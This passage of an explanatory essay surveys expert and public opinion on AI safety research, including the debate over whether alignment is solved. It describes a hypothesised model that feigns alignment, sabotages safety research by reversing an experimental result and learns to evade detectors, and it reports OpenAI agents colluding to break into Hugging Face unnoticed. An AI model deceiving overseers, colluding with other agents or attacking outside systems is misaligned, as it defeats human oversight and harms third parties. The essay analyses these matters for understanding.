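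The inputs are very rough. Chatbots estimated the effort, and their estimates for AI safety sometimes didn't overlap. The calculation also assumes that more labour brings steady progress on a problem, which a theorist waiting for a new idea would deny.

### What leaders would pay more for

In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey about risks and priorities. Fifty-nine agreed to publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

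The survey asked whether the people working on such risks should put more or less into each area "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more of this work. Making the long-term future better, beyond merely surviving, averaged +0.51. Preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that motivates much alignment research, averaged −0.14.

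That last figure is surprising but fragile. The 59 people's answers total −8, so the average would turn positive if nine of them each moved one step up the scale. Nearly all of the negative lean came from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more.

Respondents could also choose, from a list of 14 fields, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research ranked tenth, with 15% choosing it. If everyone had picked three fields at random, each field would have got about 21% (3/14).

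The question was about extra resources, so the answers don't necessarily amount to an admission that technical research achieves little, as a critic might conclude. A respondent could value the existing work highly and still think advocacy was further behind. Attendees who wrote papers for the meeting broadly agreed that the field is short of talented people, not money. One commenter guessed that respondents understood "on the current margin" differently. Some may have asked for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and marked something down to fund the rest.

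The same commenter objected more seriously that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, then promoted memos by prominent members of the group. Several of these memos argued for more work on human takeovers. A poll of the readers then found strong support for this work, and the organisers described this as the view of the field's leaders. The commenter estimated that the group represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

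An organiser conceded that some people had answered the survey after reading the memos and the agenda, but thought many had probably answered before. The organiser didn't have full data on who had read what. Attendees' votes had soon replaced the organisers' own choice of which memos to feature, and some of the memos first featured did poorly. Comparing early and late answers might show how much the memos mattered, but it couldn't correct for who was invited. The survey is good evidence of what one influential network wanted in early 2026, but theorists such as Yudkowsky, academic machine learning researchers and campaigners for a pause might have answered quite differently.

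### The belief that alignment is nearly solved

Some researchers have lost interest in further alignment work because they think it has gone well. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, left his safety job in December 2025. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work because he thinks current methods will be enough.

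Garriga-Alonso's first reason, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), is the way developers now build AI. Systems like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, gave no hint of how a machine might learn human values. Language models start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, so they already understand those values fairly well when developers begin to train their behaviour. He compares today's models to a very clever twelve-year-old, nice and somewhat naive, and says he is fairly convinced, but not fully, that alignment will happen by default.

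He also thinks developers can recover from failures, because AI has improved smoothly and new models cost so much to build that no single one is likely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. When a model behaves badly, developers can correct the next one, much as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. Each aligned model can also help people supervise its slightly more capable successor.

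Garriga-Alonso told an Anthropic researcher that alignment is on track partly because Anthropic's staff are doing a great job, and that the world would be in terrible shape if everyone quit. He claims that the present level of investment is working and that other people should do something else. This contradicts the complaint that the field's results are worth little, although it makes additional work look less valuable.

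In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Transformer reports that he found current models more aligned than he had expected and is optimistic about using trusted but weaker models to monitor stronger ones.

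Even his new estimate leaves a strong case for research. Suppose the risk is 5%, and some project would remove one hundredth of it. With 8 billion people alive, the project would save

0.05 × 0.01 × 8 billion = 4 million

lives on average. Someone who accepts Dalrymple's figure could still think that nobody knows of such a project, but that is an argument about tractability.

Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards a little with each model. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, similarly says that simple forms of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, but he thinks many methods will start to break down once models are far more capable than people.

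### Hubinger's case that the hard part is still ahead

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods, made the fullest reply in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He begins by agreeing with the optimists that most current language models are pretty well aligned. He would expect developers to succeed if they only had to remove bad behaviour that they could easily detect.

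Like Bowkis and colleagues, Hubinger worries about systems whose work people can't check. He thinks people can still check what today's models do, although models increasingly help them read long records.

He also revisited three ways training might produce a model with the wrong goals. In early 2024 he had estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

| Possible source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
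|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Further training that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | This has happened, but the bad characters were easy to spot |
| Heavy training on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and developers have hardly begun it |

The argument for the last of these has four steps:

1. Developers train models on long tasks such as running a company, because such models are valuable. Gaining money and influence helps with these tasks.
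2. Enough of this training produces an agent that pursues long-term goals consistently.
3. If those goals are wrong, the agent pretends to be aligned so that nobody changes them.
4. The pretence earns good scores, so training on results no longer corrects the goals.

Garriga-Alonso rejects the last two steps. He expects models to keep reasoning in the human ways they learned from text, and to accept correction if developers teach them to. Developers can also inspect a model's internal activity and chain of thought instead of relying on results. Hubinger answers that a model could sabotage safety research without writing much down, for example by reversing the sign of an experimental result. Detecting misalignment might not be enough either, since training a model against the detector could teach it to evade detection.

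They also disagree about whether developers could recover from a failure. Hubinger accepts that one new model probably couldn't take over the world, but argues that a misaligned one could help design its successor and pass on its goals. He adds that AI improves exponentially, so each model will be further ahead of its supervisor than the last one was. Another participant pointed out that this depends on the unit. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, but its logarithm has grown linearly, and so have some common indices of capability. None of these directly measures how hard it is for one model to supervise the next.

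Both men think the current level of investment is working for today's models, so their dispute is about future ones. Hubinger would use today's models to study the problem that future models pose. He wants more work on interpretability and scalable oversight, and more experiments in which researchers deliberately create a misaligned model and try to repair it. He shares Wentworth's fear that the hardest problems remain, but thinks the way to approach them is through work Wentworth dismisses, such as scalable oversight.

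### Improving, but too slowly

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, takes a position between Garriga-Alonso's and Hubinger's. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), which plots his intuitions rather than data, he writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable. But people are also giving them more important work, and he thinks alignment is not improving fast enough to compensate.

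A simple calculation shows how this can happen:

expected harm = failures per task × number of tasks × harm per failure

If developers halve the failure rate while the number of tasks doubles and the harm per failure triples, expected harm is three times what it was.

Barak lists dishonesty, reward hacking and resistance to hostile inputs among the unsolved problems, and wants more research on systems of very many agents. He expects alignment to take many rounds of experiment, not just one clever idea. He warns against waiting for AI to solve it, because companies will meanwhile use AI for increasingly dangerous tasks.

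Barak and Hubinger disagree about whether people can still reliably supervise models, which matters for Garriga-Alonso's plan. Hubinger wrote in November that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. Barak wrote four months later that models had arguably passed the level at which human supervision is reliable. He finds it encouraging that alignment kept improving anyway. Models show little scheming or collusion, so developers can use them to monitor one another. If that changed, he says, it would be hard even to measure how aligned they were.

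All these statements predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agent that cited its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue counts against Barak's hope, since monitoring works only if models don't go along with one another. The incident fits the other two views more easily. Garriga-Alonso expects failures that people can survive and learn from. Hubinger expects early failures to be easy to recognise, and this agent wrote down its reasoning.

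### Who stays in the field

Safety researchers can tell when a benchmark is weak or a method fails outside a demonstration, so their doubts should be taken seriously. But they also have careers to protect. A company's employees have reasons to say that its models are well aligned, and researchers who live on grants have reasons to say that much remains to be done. Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more convincing. Garriga-Alonso gave up a job in line with his view, and Hubinger first wrote his warning for colleagues at Anthropic, whose products depend on the methods he doubts.

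In AE Studio's survey, leaders of alignment organisations were unusually optimistic about life in general, so their hopes for the field may partly reflect the temperament of people who become leaders.

Surveys also miss people who have left the field. Departures like those of MIRI's leaders, who gave up on solving alignment in time, make the remaining researchers look more hopeful, while departures like Garriga-Alonso's make them look less hopeful. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers think the field is not on track and 40 think it is. If half of the 40 leave because they see no point in continuing, the doubters become 60 of 80, and their share rises from 60% to 75% although nobody has changed their mind.

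## What other AI researchers and the public attend to

Few AI papers are about safety, but that doesn't show what other AI researchers think of safety research. Someone who works on medical imaging may consider alignment a waste of time, or may consider it vital and be glad that others work on it. Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict. In one, 72% wanted more safety research, while in the other, about 3% said their greatest worry was existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

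### The two surveys

The 72% comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts asks people who have published at leading machine learning venues how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, with five possible answers from "much less" to "much more". The share who chose "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and was about 70% in 2023, according to DailyAI. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The share in that round was 72%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site.

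AI Impacts collected the 2022 answers between June and August, a few months before ChatGPT came out, so nearly all of the rise came before the chatbot boom. The share has hardly moved since. But the question asks for a comparison with the present, and safety research has grown a great deal since 2022. People who answer "more" now may want much more of it than people who gave that answer in 2022.

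In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read 3,718 answers and gave each up to three labels. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk. Respondents were asked for only one worry, so the other 97% did not necessarily dismiss the danger.

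| | AI Impacts, fourth round | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2024 | June–July 2024 |
| People invited | 19,874 authors who published at six leading venues in 2023 | 99,516 authors, drawn at random from those who posted AI preprints from 2020 to early 2024 |
| People who responded | 2,052 (10%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Responses analysed | 1,580 (8.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

Both surveys record opinions from 2024, so neither can show how researchers reacted to the incidents of 2026.

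### How one researcher can give both answers

A researcher might expect fake videos to damage every election from now on and also put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She would name fake videos as her greatest worry because they are already here, so she would not be among the 3%. She would still be among the 72%, because she thinks society should do more safety research.

The AI Impacts results suggest that many people are like her. In the latest round, 51% of respondents put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10% or more. But when respondents rated a list of scenarios for the next thirty years, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would help to spread false information, and only 46% felt that way about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Misinformation worried more people in both surveys, even though the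 AI Impacts survey raised the subject of extinction.

Other studies have got both kinds of answer from the same people. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Yet when asked to choose their top three concerns, no more than 26.8% of them chose any one risk.

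The news site Cybernews found something similar when it surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Nearly two-thirds thought it plausible that AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But misalignment ranked behind malicious use (37.9%) and economic and political upheaval (28.2%) as the main danger of the next decade, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team had separate labels for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). With existential risk, these cover at most 12% of answers, since some answers had several labels. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an essay by Karanam, the team's main coder, concludes that the survey suggests they are not. The survey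 can't support that conclusion, because it asked what worried people most, not whether extinction worried them at all.

The AI Impacts question has a different weakness. "More" is an easy answer because respondents can call for society to do more safety research without having to do any of the work themselves. AI Impacts also defines safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks instead of improving its capabilities, so somebody who wants better detectors for fake videos could answer "much more". The 72% is therefore a poor measure of support for alignment research in particular.

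### How far to trust the samples

O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts surveys treat researchers as forecasters with special knowledge of the future, which hides how uncertain and varied the researchers' views are. They also point out that the organisation behind the surveys focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the framing.

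AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation doesn't mention risk and describes the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts pays respondents, to attract people with no particular interest in the subject, and 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. AI Impacts also contrasts its 15% response rate in 2023 with the UCL survey's 4%, which counts only the responses that the UCL team analysed. Counted the same way, the latest AI Impacts round had a response rate of 8.0%, so its advantage has shrunk.

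In a forum discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano considered how much bias there could be if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. If *s* is the share in the survey, then

true share = *s* / (3 − 2*s*)

Christiano was discussing the roughly 40% of respondents who gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. Correcting for the bias would reduce that share to 18%. The same correction would reduce the share of AI researchers in favour of more safety research from 72% to 46%, which is still nearly half. Most of the gap between 72% and 3% must therefore come from differences between the questions.

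The probabilities themselves deserve less trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing among the known problems of expert surveys, and the latest AI Impacts round is an example. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave the automation of every occupation the same chance only by 2098, and it is hard to see how both could be right.

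People can also change what a probability means when they repeat it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI cites a median view of about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The question behind that figure was about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which includes futures where people survive without power.

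### Familiarity and concern

Researchers may dismiss the danger from AI because they don't know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and got 111 answers. Many respondents had never heard of basic safety concepts or knew them only by name.

| Concept | Share who had at most heard of it |
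|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The last two concepts are ordinary machine learning theory, so researchers often know little about parts of their own subject as well. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

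People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The first group had only about 26 people, so the 15% is about four people.

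Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether reading about alignment makes people worried or worried people read about alignment. A person's job can also make them both familiar with alignment and worried about it. Around ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and they knew the vocabulary and took the danger seriously. They could produce a good part of the correlation even if familiarity had no effect on anybody else.

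Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. This is possible, but Field's own experiment doesn't support it. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the same statements again. Three were warnings about technology and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. The choice of passage made no significant difference to the ratings. But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage. The reading also took less than five minutes, and a course on alignment might do more.

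### Why sceptical researchers work on other things

Outright hostility to safety research seems rare. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that it often slows important progress and wastes time, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. 43% said these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

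Many researchers think the danger is remote. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought that existing machine learning methods could produce it. Safety researchers reply that the forecast dates keep getting closer and that the research could take decades. The AI Impacts median forecast for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. People who find the 2098 estimate more believable will still think there is plenty of time. Opinion remained divided in October 2026, though some of the disagreement must be about what "AGI" means. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% of the Cybernews sample thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough and 22.3% thought it already existed.

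Others trust ordinary engineering. If AI systems are tools without goals of their own, as 37% of Field's respondents expected, people can fix them as they fix other faulty products, and 35% agreed that people can always turn them off. Safety researchers reply that instrumental convergence would give a system a reason to resist being turned off. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests a simpler reply, that people won't turn off a system they believe is behaving. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know that their agents had attacked another company, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Still, OpenAI found out and could correct its systems, as those who trust engineering would predict. The two sides disagree about whether people will get the same chance with more capable systems.

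A third group accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks its other dangers matter more than extinction. Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger because he expects AI to control the information people see. O'Donovan and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to deal with risks that already concern the public. Safety researchers usually reply that even a small chance of extinction outweighs these harms, and that some work helps with both. For example, a method that stops a chatbot from deceiving its users today might later stop a more capable system from deceiving its supervisors. Someone like LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction near zero, won't be persuaded by the first reply but might accept the second.

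The last common reason is that the research is speculative. One of Field's respondents complained that an assigned passage had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) similarly argues that the probabilities of doom AI researchers exchange sound scientific but have no data behind them. AI Impacts grants that such forecasts are rough, but replies that anyone who decides how quickly to build AI is already relying on a guess about the danger, and that stating the guess helps. The better reply is that much safety research doesn't depend on these probabilities. Whether a model cheats on its tests is an ordinary empirical question, although drawing conclusions about superintelligence from the answer remains speculative.

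Researchers may also have less choice than these reasons imply. A majority of the UCL respondents were concerned that industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. A researcher can want more safety research and still work on whatever an employer or a grant pays for. That would help explain why such a small share of papers is about safety when 72% of researchers support more research on it.

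### Worry, priority and rules

In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

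Using a chatbot while fearing extinction is less odd than it seems, because one person quitting would change nothing. But the poll shows only what people say when asked about AI, without having to weigh it against the cost of living, health care or war. If the public resembles AI researchers in this respect, far fewer than 53% would name AI when asked for the country's most important problem. Politicians respond more to the problems people consider most important than to those they express concern about when asked, because each person has only one vote, however many concerns they have.

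Everyday problems also rank high among the public's worries about AI itself. In a 2023 survey of the British public, which O'Donovan and colleagues used for comparison, people were most concerned about disinformation, the use of their data without consent, and cybercrime, followed by worse customer service.

Support for regulation is a separate matter. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center in which both the American public and AI experts wanted more regulation. But according to Portfolio, 56% of the experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. So people don't have to agree about AI's prospects to want it regulated. Regulation also needn't produce any research. For example, a law that requires labels on AI-generated videos would satisfy many voters without funding any work on alignment.

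### How national security practitioners rank the danger

Officials answer much as researchers do. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the American government. Of the threats that advanced AI poses to national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries in their top three. They were still very worried about losing control. Their median estimate of the chance that AI operates outside human control within ten years was 33%. Of those who answered both relevant questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

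The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, supported the survey, and people already worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. But the survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have caused the respondents' alarm.

These practitioners mostly want institutional changes. They thought the biggest gaps in defence were slow responses, weak legal frameworks and poor coordination, and that technical gaps mattered less. They also agreed that the government lacks an independent capacity to test AI systems. Building that capacity would be closer to safety research, because somebody would have to develop the tests.

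### The rise in attention in 2026

The claim that everyone's attention is elsewhere became harder to defend in the summer of 2026. According to Insider.gr, people who warned of an AI catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while economic hopes and fears got most of the attention. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* at its launch. Parmy Olson counted about a third as many safety staff at four leading companies, so most of the signatories probably worked on something else.

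The agent incidents followed. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. One of his posts had 24.1 million views two days later, according to a copy in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Evan Hubinger backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Christiano also backed him and saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The dispute reached many people outside the field,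 according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

AI researchers may have become more cautious too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the respondents to the Cybernews survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. When AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 which pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower one. But the two surveys asked different questions, and even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 10 points.

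### Has it become attention to safety research?

So far, most demands are for slower development and outside checks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for both in September. At the end of that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. TVW also describes a voluntary arrangement under which American intelligence agencies can examine frontier models before release.

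These measures could unintentionally help safety researchers. Audits may create jobs for people who design tests, and a slower pace would give everyone more time to solve Wei Dai's illegible problems, even if nobody hired another researcher. But auditors can only use the methods that exist. If no test can tell a well-behaved model from one that is hiding its goals, an audit can't either, and it might reassure people who ought to stay worried. A government could carry out all of these measures without expanding alignment research.

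The growth in safety papers can't settle the question either, because even the 2026 count includes only papers submitted before the summer's alarm. If the alarm does draw people into the field, the first signs would appear in papers submitted for 2027 and in later counts of staff and grants.

### The complaint that extinction gets too much attention

Many critics instead think the extreme risks of AI get too much attention. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate with extreme promises and threats, which may alienate the public and keep ordinary people out of decisions about AI. Shendruk thinks the talk of extinction distracts from what is really going on. TVW reports that others fear this talk will lead to rules that favour the technology giants over smaller competitors.

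This complaint and the safety researchers' own can both be true, because this one is mostly about press coverage and theirs is mostly about how much research is done. Similarly, a rare disease can be in the newspapers for a month while only three laboratories study it.

The evidence that talk of extinction distracts AI researchers is weak. In the Cybernews survey, weeks after Coxon's resignation, more of them still chose malicious use than misalignment as the main danger. In the AI Impacts survey, concern about misinformation was far more common than concern about misaligned AI, despite years of warnings about extinction. People seem able to worry about both. Officials and journalists may be less able to, because they have to choose which hearing to call or which story to run, but none of these surveys measured their choices.

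The prediction about large companies has not been properly tested. The White House accord imposes no legal duties, so it can't have burdened small companies with costs only large ones can afford. Binding rules would be a fairer test, particularly if they made every developer pay for an outside audit.
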